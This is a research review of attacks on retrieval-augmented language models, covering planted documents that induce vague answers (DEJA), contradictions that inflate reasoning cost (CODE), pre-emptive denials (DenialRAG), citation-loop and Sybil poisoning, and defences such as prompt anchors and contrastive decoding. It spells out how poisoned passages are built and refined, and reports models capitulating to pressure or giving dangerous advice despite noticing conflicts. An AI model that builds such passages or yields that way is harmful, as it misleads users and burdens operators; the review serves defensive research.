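Earlier "jamming" attacks planted documents that made a RAG system refuse to answer, and its operators could easily notice the refusals. *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, published in April 2026, introduces DEJA, an attack that aims to cause soft failures rather than refusals by planting a document containing an invented conflict or ambiguity.

Each document contains the question, a passage that leads smoothly into the doubt, and the doubt itself. The attacker's language model writes several versions of the doubt, tests each on the system, and revises the most successful ones. A second model scores the replies for usefulness, based on whether they resolve the question, give specific facts and avoid padding.

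The researchers compared DEJA with three older kinds of attack, which they adapted to the same goal. The table shows the percentage of soft failures, then the percentage of refusals, averaged over Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEJA | 87 / 1 | 81 / 11 | 97 / 0 |
| PoisonedRAG | 47 / 5 | 30 / 35 | 78 / 2 |
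| Jamming | 37 / 17 | 27 / 44 | 74 / 9 |
| Prompt injection | 51 / 23 | 38 / 59 | 79 / 13 |

DEJA's soft-failure rate ranged from 79.9% to 98.5% across models and question sets, and refusal rates stayed below 15%. The comparison favours DEJA because the same score was used to guide its revisions and to judge whether it had succeeded. All four attacks did well on financial questions, so either those answers are easy to make vague or the scorer rates them as vague too readily.

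Repeatedly revising the planted doubt mattered less than the attack's basic design. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, a document containing the first, unrevised version of the doubt caused soft failures 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the full attack. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 78 questions, which would make the difference about six questions. Removing the passage that leads into the doubt had a clearer effect on refusals, which rose from 13% to 24%. An abrupt change of subject seems to make the model reject the material instead of hedging.

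Retrieving more documents didn't reduce the effect of the planted doubt. When the number rose from four to ten, Mistral-7B's soft-failure rate rose from 86% to 92%, and the rates for the Llama models hardly changed. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, adding correct texts made false claims much less effective, but those texts all stated the right answer. The extra documents in the soft-failure tests were ordinary search results, many of which may not have mentioned it. Doubt may also be harder to counter with correct texts, since it only has to make the model less likely to choose an answer.

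The researchers attribute soft failures to safety training, which encourages models to hedge when uncertain. This is plausible, but they compared different attacks, not models with and without that training. Their main results come from small, old models, and they did only limited tests on newer commercial ones. A model that reads about a conflict can reasonably mention it, but should still give the answer its other sources support.

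### Contradictions that prolong reasoning

The planted passages that prolonged reasoning in *CODE* (January 2026) contain three statements that give slightly different numbers, each with a plausible explanation, such as a different rule about what to count. Each passage also includes a claim about how many of the statements are true, but the evidence in the passage supports a different total. A model that tries to reconcile all of this can keep checking for a long time, because no interpretation makes everything consistent. It should instead drop the unsupported claim about how many statements are true and decide which number answers the question.

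One language model plans the contradiction and a second turns it into a readable passage. A third repeatedly changes the passage's style and keeps the versions that make the target model reason longest. The researchers planted one passage for each of 200 numerical questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, a similar dataset, and the retriever found the planted passage every time.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, HotpotQA | Increase | Accuracy (%) | Increase, MuSiQue | Accuracy, MuSiQue (%) |
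|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 | 20.79× | 50 → 75 | 13.67× | 35 → 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 | 6.92× | 57 → 72 | 5.51× | 42 → 70 |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 | 24.72× | 54 → 78 | 21.58× | 39 → 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 | 10.41× | 50 → 62 | 8.05× | 41 → 56 |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 | 7.55× | 72 → 81 | 5.32× | 51 → 70 |

Accuracy rose in every case, although the paper describes it as unaffected. This is probably because one of the three statements contains the correct number, so a model that lacked the fact could find it in the planted passage. The results show that an attacker can hide the extra computation by supplying the right answer along with the contradiction, but they don't show that contradictions leave a model's judgement intact.

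The increases are even larger, at 12.7 to 43.5 times, when the researchers average the ratios for individual questions. Questions that normally need little reasoning can dominate that average. If one question goes from 100 tokens to 4,000 and another from 4,000 to 8,000, the average ratio is 21, but total use has grown only 2.9 times. The increases of 5.32 to 24.72 times compare average token counts, so they are a better guide to the total cost.

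In an ablation, the researchers tested the passages before and after the style changes to see what each part of the attack contributed. The contradiction alone caused most of the increase in token use, and the style changes added less in most models. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.2, token use rose from 1,549 without a planted passage to 7,446 with three conflicting statements and 8,460 with four. Accuracy was 89% with three and 82% with four, so a stronger contradiction may eventually cause errors too.

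However, the ablation didn't include a passage that gives several numbers without contradicting itself. Some of the extra reasoning might come from comparing three definitions, which would take time even if they were compatible. The ablation shows that the original passage matters more than its style, but not how much of the effect comes from the contradiction. The countermeasures the researchers tried reduced the extra reasoning but didn't eliminate it.

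### Denying the correct answer in advance

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) moved the flat denial from the conversation into a document. For each question, a language model wrote a passage of at most 100 words. The passage states a wrong answer and includes the question's key terms. It then names the correct answer, gives an invented reason for rejecting it, and reaffirms the wrong answer with an appeal to authority. Most earlier attacks avoided naming the correct answer, apparently because doing so might remind the model under attack of it.

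The researchers tested eight models on 100 questions from each of three sets, using only questions that the system normally answered correctly. On four of the models, they also changed one part of the passage at a time. The table averages the results over those models and all three sets.

| Version of the passage | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 75.3 |
| One-sentence denial | 70.7 |
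| Correction that doesn't name the correct answer | 66.5 |
| No key terms from the question | 65.2 |
| Denial moved to the end | 63.3 |
| No denial | 58.2 |

Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17.1 percentage points, more than any other change. A one-sentence denial recovered almost three quarters of that loss, so the elaborate explanation contributed little. In conversations, too, flat denial alone makes models abandon many correct answers. Still, the attack succeeded 58.2% of the time without any denial, so most of its success came from the false claim.

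Moving the denial to the end of the passage lowered success by 12 points, which is puzzling because the denial was already the third of four parts. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that the passage works better if it settles the conflict early. The move also meant the passage no longer ended by reaffirming the wrong answer, which could matter just as much.

The scoring may exaggerate how much the denial helps the attack. An attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the model gave the right answer and mentioned that one source disagreed. A passage that names both answers seems more likely to produce such a reply. Reading a sample of replies from each version would show how often this happened.

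DenialRAG succeeded 83.5% of the time on four cheaper models and 53.2% on four that the paper calls frontier models, including the much older GPT-4o. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as outdated, fell less between the two groups, from 76.5% to 64.7%. Against GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 31% to 44% for DenialRAG. A model can check the denial of a familiar fact against what it learned in training, but that doesn't show whether the fact has changed since. Newer models weren't always more resistant. DenialRAG's average success rate was 52.3% on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5.

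### Noticing a contradiction without acting on it

A model might point out that two documents disagree about whether a treatment is safe, then recommend the treatment anyway. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) studies this problem in four-turn conversations about health, finance, technical safety and the environment. The user asks a general question and a follow-up, then asks the model to reconcile its sources, and finally asks for a recommendation. Each turn adds new documents and keeps the earlier ones in context.

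The researchers planted misleading material that either claimed false authority or confused the meaning of terms, and they varied when it appeared. They collected more than 50,000 scored replies. The table shows results for the four main models without special instructions.

| Model | Mentioned the conflict in the third turn (%) | Gave a dangerous recommendation in the fourth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 |
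| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 67 |

The models that mentioned conflicts most often also gave the most dangerous advice, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Comparing conversations with the same model is more informative. Each model was about as likely to give dangerous advice whether or not it had mentioned the conflict, with a difference of less than 10 percentage points.

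These measurements are rough. Yu and colleagues searched for keywords to find mentions of a conflict, and "however" made up 41% to 68% of the matches. The main automated judge rated 41% of a sample of replies as dangerous, while people rated only 15% that way. Such errors could hide a real connection between noticing a conflict and giving safe advice.

The human ratings are therefore better evidence. In these ratings, the difference between conversations with and without a mention of conflict ranged from −2.2 to +1.3 points across the four models. The annotators agreed fairly well about both danger (kappa 0.66) and mentions of conflict (kappa 0.71). But the 450 rated pairs of replies were spread over several comparisons, so a modest connection in any one model could have gone undetected.

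Telling models that they could express uncertainty had mixed results. Llama-3-8B mentioned the conflict in 92% of conversations instead of 24%, but its automated danger rate rose from 39% to 47%. Qwen2.5-7B's mentions rose from 51% to 87%, and its dangerous recommendations fell by roughly half. Human ratings confirmed the direction of that improvement. Encouraging models to mention a conflict can help some of them, but mentioning it is not enough to make a recommendation safe.

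Yu and colleagues also report that the gap grows with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the danger rate rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion. However, they used a different judge for the largest model, and it overestimated danger more than the main judge did. Human raters found a similar trend among replies that mentioned the conflict, where the dangerous share rose from 33% to 91%. These samples were small, and the 91%, reported as 90.9%, could represent just 10 out of 11 replies.

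The models may have detected the conflict but failed to use it. In 100 replies from Qwen2.5-7B, attention to words marking a contradiction was two to four times as high when the advice was dangerous as when it was safe. The model is therefore unlikely to have overlooked those words, but this doesn't explain what went wrong.

### Documents that cite only one another

No published experiment appears to plant documents that cite only one another and measure how much the citations add to the attack's effect. The closest example is Stoner's personal demonstration in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*. He created a website about a fictitious championship, cited it on Wikipedia, and asked several language models who the champion was. The two pages looked like separate sources, but the claim on both came from him. He tested only one invented fact and had no version without the Wikipedia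 citation, so the demonstration can't show how much the Wikipedia page added.

In principle, such citations should add no evidence. Suppose a genuine report doubles the odds that a claim is true. If five copies of it appear, the odds should still only double, but a reader who counts all six as independent will multiply them by 64. If the documents cite only one another, no genuine report supports them at all. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates the same counting error and finds that estimates get rapidly worse as the number of reports from one source grows, though it doesn't test real models.

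Experiments suggest that some models treat copies of a report as additional evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people, supported by news reports from invented outlets. When three outlets carried the same report instead of one, Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%, and that of phi4, another small model, rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

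When a note said that all three reports came from one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, while the two small models hardly changed their answers. Gemini also rejected true claims that carried the note. It had accepted most claims supported by a single report, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than counting the copies as one source. Documents in a citation loop would carry no such note, and each would appear to have outside support.

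The wording of coordinated documents also matters. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave Qwen2.5-72B six planted passages that supported the same wrong answer, two that supported the right one and two others. The model gave the attacker's answer to 22.8% of questions when the six were worded differently, and to 4.0% when they were nearly identical. But it answered only 19.2% of questions correctly with the differently worded passages and 16.4% with the near-identical ones. The near-identical passages mostly led to refusals or other wrong answers, so counting only the attacker's answer would have missed most of the damage.

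None of these passages established its credibility by citing another. *ToxicRAG* comes close, but it asserts a consensus within a single passage. *CiteShade* (2026) attacks citations differently, by making a model credit a source other than the one that produced its answer. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that relied on the same evidence appeared to confirm one another, and acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% even when a judge could see the original material. A direct test of circular support would give a model the same false documents in two conditions, changing only whether they cite one another.

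## How the effects compare

No published experiment appears to compare doubt, contradiction or circular argument with retrieval poisoning on the same models and questions. A few recent studies come close by keeping the wrong answer fixed and changing who endorses it, where it appears in the prompt, or what argument comes with it.

### The closest experiments

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a short note endorsing a wrong answer. The note either attributed the answer to a verified source or came from a user who claimed to be an expert and "pretty sure". In seven of the eight models, the verified-source note changed between 45% and 88% of correct answers, and in most of those seven it was more harmful than the user's claim. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both notes, and neither made Gemini 3.1 Pro less accurate.

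Some of the gap between source and user may come from the wording. "Pretty sure" is weaker than a flat statement, and when Kumar and Chopra varied the source's wording in five open models, the hedged version always changed the fewest answers. A planted web page can include a claim that it is verified, but a RAG system wouldn't normally present it as verified. The user also spoke before the model had answered, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to make a model change an answer it has already given.

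Agreeing with a wrong source and agreeing with a wrong user seem to be partly separate weaknesses inside the models. In Qwen3.5-27B, Kumar and Chopra removed a pattern of internal activity associated with endorsements from sources. Agreement with the wrong source fell by 69.6 percentage points, and agreement with the wrong user fell by only 16.8. Removing the pattern associated with users lowered agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6. Training a model to resist users' wrong claims may therefore leave it nearly as trusting of documents as before.

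*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested the same Qwen model on 300 questions that it almost never got wrong, placing an identical note at different points in the prompt. Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user's message, still ahead of the question, changed the error rate by 3.4 points for a bare claim and 5.6 points for a claim with a false argument. Moving it from before the question to after the answer options had a much larger effect, raising the error rate by 7.8 points for the bare claim but lowering it by 27.3 points for the claim with an argument. Many RAG systems put documents before the question, whereas a user's objection comes after it, so a simple comparison of their effects would partly measure the effect of position.

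A weak comparison can also create a difference that isn't there. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the code assigned to an invented item. The model adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool returned it, and in none of 22 when an earlier assistant message stated it. In a repeat run, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. When Bronder announced both records in advance and put them in the same final message, plain text misled the model in all 60 trials and the tool result misled it in 57.

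Two other studies combine documents with a user's influence. Amirshahi and colleagues varied both in their health experiment, but the user presupposed an answer without arguing for it. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) sets user pressure against genuine expert evidence, so it doesn't test poisoned documents.

### Why published percentages can't be set side by side

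Unlike flip rates, many attack success rates cover every question attacked, including those the system already got wrong and those for which the retriever never found the planted text.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress* (a different study from *RAGSTRESS*), use the same denominator as a flip rate. They took questions that each of 15 systems answered correctly without documents, then supplied a passage edited to support a specific wrong answer. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted that answer about 20% of the time when its instructions gave documents priority even if they seemed mistaken, and about 8% when it could rely on its own knowledge. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were about 16% and 6%. The developer's instructions can therefore more than double the result, even with the right denominator.

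Studies also differ in what counts as success. A flat denial succeeds if the model switches to any wrong answer, but most poisoning attacks succeed only if it gives a particular one. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared users who asserted the opposite view with users who merely disputed the model's answer. Models vulnerable to one kind of pressure weren't necessarily vulnerable to the other, and the average rank correlation between the two across ten models was −0.01. An opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 points, while a mild dispute raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7. A document that names a false answer is more like an opposing opinion, so the flip rate for "Are you sure?" is a poor comparison for poisoning attacks. Au and Noronha's philosophical arguments have no target answer, and *CODE*'s documents are meant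 to lengthen reasoning, so neither study's results can be converted to an attack success rate.

Success rates also depend on how hedged replies are counted. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one rate that counts only replies supporting the false answer and another that also counts replies treating both answers as plausible. In one test, the figures were 39% and 64%. Each attack in that study also used its own false answers, some of which may have been easier to believe than others.

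The number of attempts varies too. A user can keep trying, and some document attacks allow revisions or plant five texts per question.

### Converting a flip rate and an attack success rate

*Architecture Matters* reports the same results with several denominators, which makes a conversion possible. It tested GPT-5-mini on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question. In a standard RAG system that retrieved ten passages, a plainly written false passage succeeded on 32.8% of questions. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the attacker's answer and didn't settle on the correct one.

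Suppose the same system abandoned 35% of its correct answers when a user flatly denied them. That is the share o4-mini lost in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Suppose also that a quarter of the new answers happened to match the one the attacker wanted.

| What is counted | User's denial (invented example) | Planted passage (*Architecture Matters*) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual headline figure | 296 of 847 (35%) | 302 of 921 (32.8%) |
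| Only questions answered correctly without an attack | 296 of 847 (35%) | 260 of 847 (30.7%) |
| Also, only the attacker's chosen answer | 74 of 847 (8.7%) | 260 of 847 (30.7%) |
| Also, only cases in which the text reached the model | 74 of 847 (8.7%) | 260 of about 527 (49.3%) |

The headline figures for the passage and the user are almost equal, but on the strictest base the passage is more than five times as effective as the user. If the user had three attempts, each with an independent 8.7% chance of success, the user's figure would rise to about 24%. A user who named a specific wrong answer would probably succeed even more often, since at least 98% of the errors in Ni's tests matched the answer named in the note.

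An operator estimating the overall risk should include in the base the cases where the retriever missed the passage, but a researcher asking whether documents are more persuasive than denials should leave them out.

Few papers report enough for an exact conversion, but accuracy without an attack gives limits. If *a* is that accuracy and *s* is the attack success rate over all questions, the share of correct answers replaced by the attacker's lies between

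(*s* − (1 − *a*)) ÷ *a* and *s* ÷ *a*

with 0 and 100% as outer limits. The lower figure assumes that the attack succeeded on every question the system would have got wrong anyway, and the upper figure that it succeeded on none of them. For the plain passage, the limits are 27.0% and 35.7%, and the true value is 30.7%. The range can be much wider. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 77% on Natural Questions without an attack, and their attack succeeded on 67% of questions in a standard system, so the share lies anywhere from 57% to 87%.

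### What an argument adds to a bare claim

*Architecture Matters* compared the plain passage with CorruptRAG-AK on four systems built on the same model. CorruptRAG-AK gives the same false answer but also calls the correct one outdated. The standard system reads ten passages at once. The agentic system decides what to search for and when to stop. In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue. The recursive system writes code to examine about 2,600 passages.

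The first two success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and where the planted passage reached the model. The last column covers all 921 questions.

| Design | Accuracy without attack (%) | Success, plain passage (%) | Success, CorruptRAG-AK (%) | Replies committed to a wrong answer, CorruptRAG-AK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 49.3 | 81.9 | 72.5 |
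| Agentic | 92.4 | 14.9 | 43.8 | 29.3 |
| Debate | 56.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 1.5 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 16.1 | 24.4 | 29.2 |

With the same model, CorruptRAG-AK's success rate ranged from 81.9% to 24.4% depending on the system's design. However, the last column, calculated from the paper's counts, ranks the systems differently. The attack counted as successful against the debate system on 478 questions, but that system committed to a wrong answer in only 14 replies, so at least 464 of the successes must have been replies that offered several answers or none. The agentic and recursive systems committed to wrong answers equally often, so the recursive system appears more resistant than the agentic one because it hedged less. It also saw far more accurate passages than the other systems, which may explain its resistance better than its way of reasoning does.

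The retriever finds CorruptRAG-AK nearly every time, but in three of the designs it finds the plain passage only about 61.5% of the time. CorruptRAG-AK's wording may also be more persuasive. To separate the two effects, the paper measured the effect of wording as the difference in success on questions for which the system had retrieved both passages. In the standard system, wording accounted for 32.2 points of a 50.2-point gap and retrieval for the other 18.0. Wording accounted for 30.2 points and retrieval for 4.3 in the agentic system, compared with 8.2 and 0.2 in the recursive one. In the debate system, wording made no clear difference. Some of the measured wording effect may not come from CorruptRAG-AK's argument, because the passage also opens by repeating the question, and the model reads that too.

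Wang and colleagues built their passage in steps, which allows a more direct comparison between assertion and argument. They tested each version on 100 questions in a standard system and in three systems designed to handle conflicting evidence. AstuteRAG has the model state what it already knows, then reconciles that with the documents. FaithfulRAG checks individual facts against the model's knowledge, and MADAM-RAG is the original version of the debate design. The table gives the percentage of replies that supported only the false answer.

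| Version of the passage | Standard | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer alone | 64 | 12 | 67 | 31 |
| With an invented event that explains it | 66 | 26 | 59 | 34 |
| With the event fitted to known facts | 65 | 28 | 63 | 35 |
| With the answer made more prominent and unnamed authorities added | 80 | 52 | 79 | 34 |
| With named authorities | 82 | 58 | 80 | 39 |

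A bare claim was enough to mislead the standard system on most questions. AstuteRAG usually rejected the bare claim but accepted the full passage more than half the time. This suggests that framing matters most when a system weighs documents against something else, but the evidence comes mainly from AstuteRAG. FaithfulRAG behaved much like the standard system, and the full passage misled MADAM-RAG on only eight more questions than the bare claim did.

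It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the argument. Fitting the event to known facts, the central idea of the attack, added at most four points. The largest gains came from a step that also made the false answer more prominent, so part of the gain may have come from stating the claim more forcefully.

The results in the table are for DeepSeek-V3.2, and success rates differed for other models. With AstuteRAG on the same questions, the full attack succeeded 71% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and 9% of the time against GPT-5.2. The older PoisonedRAG attack did equally well against GPT-5.2.

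*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) also found that presenting a false claim as a correction to the record worked better than contradicting other sources when a system had to justify its answer from the documents. Without that safeguard, the paper's attack succeeded on 40% of one question set, compared with 60% for CorruptRAG-AK. The paper classes CorruptRAG-AK as blunt contradiction, but *Architecture Matters* uses it as the example of persuasive framing, so these studies don't use "framing" consistently.

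Ni found a similar pattern without retrieval. On questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, a wrong note with no argument changed 27.6% of its correct answers when it had written nothing yet, but 1.9% when its own worked answer was in view. With a false argument, the figures were 40.2% and 20.5%. A visible answer and AstuteRAG's statement of the model's internal knowledge may protect in the same way, by giving the model something to compare with the claim. Both protect much better against assertion than against argument. A visible answer also made errors harder to correct. When the model's first answer was wrong, a correct note with no argument fixed 80.2% of errors with no earlier answer in view and 23.3% with one.

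### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test would put the same wrong answers to the same models by both routes, in matched wording. Ni's design is a good starting point, although it covers one model and no retrieval. The test would need the following:

1. **Questions.** For each model, select at least 620 questions that it answers correctly in repeated runs, both alone and with harmless documents. Fix one wrong answer per question for every attack. Add questions that the model gets wrong, to test whether it accepts corrections.
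2. **Texts.** For each question, write passages of similar length that express general doubt, deny the answer, argue in a circle, make a bare false claim, and support that claim with invented evidence. Write the doubt and the denial both with and without the wrong answer, because naming it has such a large effect. An irrelevant passage serves as the control.
3. **Delivery.** Present each text as a user message and as a retrieved document, before the model's first answer and after it. A document can arrive after an answer if the system searches again.
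4. **Retrieval.** Start with the document in a fixed place among ten, then repeat the test with a real retriever and report both results.
5. **Attempts.** Give each attacker one attempt, then five. The user gets five messages and the document's author gets five versions.
6. **Outcomes.** Record the chosen wrong answer, other wrong answers, hedges, refusals and tokens used. Lee also recommends allowing full replies and reporting corrections alongside abandoned answers.

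The number of questions comes from a standard calculation for paired results. Suppose that two attacks have different outcomes on 20% of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in their success rates at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

7.85 × (0.20 − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 620 questions.

With 100 questions, a common number in poisoning studies, the difference would have to be about 12 points.

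If the two routes had equal effects once timing and position were matched, the apparent advantage of documents would come from reaching the model before it answers. If documents still did more harm, that would be good evidence that models give retrieved text extra weight. The result could also vary by type of argument. Most models in the Arizona study rarely affirmed a falsehood that one user kept repeating, but *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that paraphrased repetition across retrieved documents can override what a model has learned. The test should therefore include a version that spreads the circular argument over several documents, where each restatement can seem to come from a separate source.

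### The two routes in practice

Even if the two attacks succeeded equally often, the one placed in a document could do more harm because it can reach many more people. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attack that adds text to pages deep-research agents already retrieve, for example in a comment on a popular Reddit thread. The attacker doesn't have to get a new page ranked, and the same page can appear in searches for many related questions. The agent may still cut off the comment or ignore it.

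The access an attacker needs depends on the document collection. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), five documents aimed at one query made up 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection, yet they cut a standard ranking-quality score from 0.465 to 0.183 on one dataset. Those percentages imply collections of only about 3,600 to 5,000 documents. The study measured the effect on retrieval, not on the model's answers.

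A user's pressure normally ends with the conversation, but its effects may last longer if an agent saves notes. Bronder describes how an unchecked claim could return days later looking like a verified record, although the experiments didn't test this.

The victim of a planted document may also have less reason to suspect an error. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one false page at the top of the search results sharply reduced the accuracy of every frontier model tested, even though accurate pages were available. The models' stated confidence stayed high, and they didn't search much more than usual.

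Operators can look for user pressure by comparing a model's answers before and after an objection. When a document has shaped the first answer, they have no earlier answer to compare, so they have to examine the documents. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) had a true-positive rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 13% with five retrieved documents. With ten, the rates were 99% and 58%, which means far too many false alarms.

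| | Argument from a user | Planted document |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to send messages | A way to add or edit text that the system searches, and a good guess at the questions people will ask |
| Persistence | Usually one conversation, unless the system saves the claim | Until someone removes the text or better sources displace it |
| Users reached | Usually one | Everyone whose question retrieves it |
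| Kind of harm | The model withdraws or weakens a correct answer, often confirming the user's own mistake | Someone who did nothing unusual gets a false or vague answer, or the operator pays for extra computation |
| Ease of detection | The change of answer is visible in the conversation, but the pressure can look like ordinary disagreement | Operators can inspect the text, but must find it among many others and may have no earlier answer for comparison |

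## Defences and their costs

A useful defence has to stop a model from abandoning correct answers while leaving it willing to correct wrong ones.

How much stubbornness is worth accepting depends on how often the challenged answers were right. Suppose that a share *a* of them were correct, that the model abandons a share *f* of those, and that it corrects a share *u* of the others. Then

accuracy after the challenge = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*u*

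A model might abandon 35% of its correct answers when challenged and correct 60% of its wrong ones. If a defence cuts these rates to 10% and 20%, its effect on accuracy depends on how many of the challenged answers were correct. If 80% were correct, accuracy after the challenge rises from 64% to 76%. If only 60% were correct, it falls from 63% to 62%. Users probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so the share of challenged answers that are correct may be well below the model's usual accuracy.

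In two experiments described earlier, Shapira and colleagues' changes to model weights and Ni's use of a visible first answer both made models more resistant to pressure but less open to correction. Most tests of defences measure only resistance.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is an extra instruction, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. Au and Noronha tried two such instructions against the philosophical arguments in PPT-Bench. The first, an "epistemic anchor", directs the model to keep positions that rest on evidence, and not to revise factual or safety-critical claims merely because of a philosophical point about truth, harm or selfhood. The second directs it to treat its identity as stable, whatever a user argues about the self.

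Au and Noronha tested Qwen 4B on all 90 items and Ministral 8B on 24. The anchor reduced capitulation more than any other single prompt-level defence on both models. The identity instruction helped mainly against arguments that deny a lasting self, and the two together worked best. Au and Noronha describe these effects in words and give no rates for each defence, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. They recommend the prompts for commercial models that developers reach through an API, but both models they tested were small and open.

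Asking for more thought was less reliable. In one condition, the model had to state its position and assess whether the argument changed the facts or logic behind it before answering. Sometimes it argued both sides at length and moved towards the user's view. In another, the system sampled three replies and kept the one with the least hedging and, where possible, the least change from the original answer. This had little effect, probably because a model that usually gives in will often do so in all three replies. Its listed cost was five times that of a normal reply, the highest of the six defences.

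The anchor's wording is sensible because it leaves room for new facts. By contrast, Promptfoo's *Metacognitive Prompting Lowers Resistance*, a catalogue entry on Huang and colleagues' persuasion study, recommends telling a model to maintain correct answers under pressure. A model can follow that instruction only if it can identify which of its answers are correct. If it is confidently wrong, the instruction may make it more likely to reject a valid correction. Au and Noronha didn't test their prompts with valid corrections, so their results don't show whether the anchor avoids this problem.

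### Restating the question

A long reasoning trace can draw a model's attention away from the question. To counter this, Wu and colleagues repeat the original input after the trace, just before the model answers. The method needs no training or new instructions, but the model must process the input twice.

They tested it with the distracting sentences and family stories described earlier, at the highest reasoning limit. Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points on the competition problems and on 1,200 logic questions. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was half the accuracy lost to an irrelevant sentence on the competition problems. For Qwen3-14B, it was only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the family story.

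As alternatives, Wu and colleagues tried a short summary of the request, which raised accuracy by about two points, and a fixed reminder to check for harmful content, which lowered it by about 0.4 points. The benefit therefore seems to come from repeating the question, not just from adding text near the end.

The method might not transfer to an argument. If the system repeated the whole input, it would repeat the user's objection along with the question. Repeating only the original question could help the model ignore an empty objection, but it could also distract it from a good one. The experiment included no objections.

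### Showing a model its own confidence

*Firm or Fickle?* tests a defence called Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG), which calculates a confidence score for each reply from the probabilities of its tokens. The model sees its earlier replies and their scores when it responds to the next challenge. Ordinary language models kept more of their correct answers with this method.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* tested three versions of CARG on GPT-5.1. One calculated confidence from the whole response, and another calculated it from the answer alone. The third inserted random numbers between 0.5 and 1 as a control.

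| Scores shown to GPT-5.1 | Accuracy after follow-ups (%) | Position-weighted consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.50 | 1.765 |
| From the whole response | 98.39 | 1.773 |
| From the answer only | 98.29 | 1.769 |
| Random | 98.88 | 1.778 |

The real scores failed to improve accuracy, which is unsurprising given how poorly confidence predicted correctness in this study.

The researchers offer three reasons why random scores did better. They argue that the real scores were too similar to distinguish the answers that needed protection, and that CARG favours confident answers, which need protection least. They also suggest that including any score helps, and compare the random scores to the noise that engineers add during training to stop neural networks from relying on accidental patterns. The second reason doesn't fit their description of CARG, which attaches a score to every answer. And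 if including any score helped, the real scores should also have raised accuracy.

Chance is a simpler explanation for the random scores' advantage over no scores. If the test covered the 578 questions that GPT-5.1 initially got right, with eight follow-ups each, the advantage is about 18 replies out of 4,624. In the same paper's main results, GPT-5.1 without any defence had an accuracy of 98.92% and a consistency of 1.780, both slightly better than with random scores, so the paper's two results without a defence differ from each other by more than the random scores appeared to help.

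GPT-5.1 also had almost no room to improve. Testing CARG on Claude 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1, which wavered far more often, would have been more informative. All the conversations began with correct answers, so they don't show whether a high confidence score attached to a wrong answer would make a model reject a correction.

### Contrastive decoding

A developer who controls how a model generates text can compare what it would write with and without the pressure. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. Leading Query Contrastive Decoding, which Au and Noronha adapted for PPT-Bench, runs the model on both a neutral prompt and the version with the philosophical argument, then combines the scores:

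final score = (1 + α) × neutral score − α × pressured score

The constant α controls how strongly the method pushes away from the pressured reply. Au and Noronha chose its value from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 using a separate set of items.

Suppose the only possible answers are "prime" and "composite", and α = 0.5. After a neutral question about 97, "prime" leads by 2 points, which gives it a probability of 88%. After a sceptical argument, it trails by 1 point, at 27%. The combined lead is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5 points, or 97%. The method more than cancels the argument, because "prime" is now more probable than it was after the neutral question.

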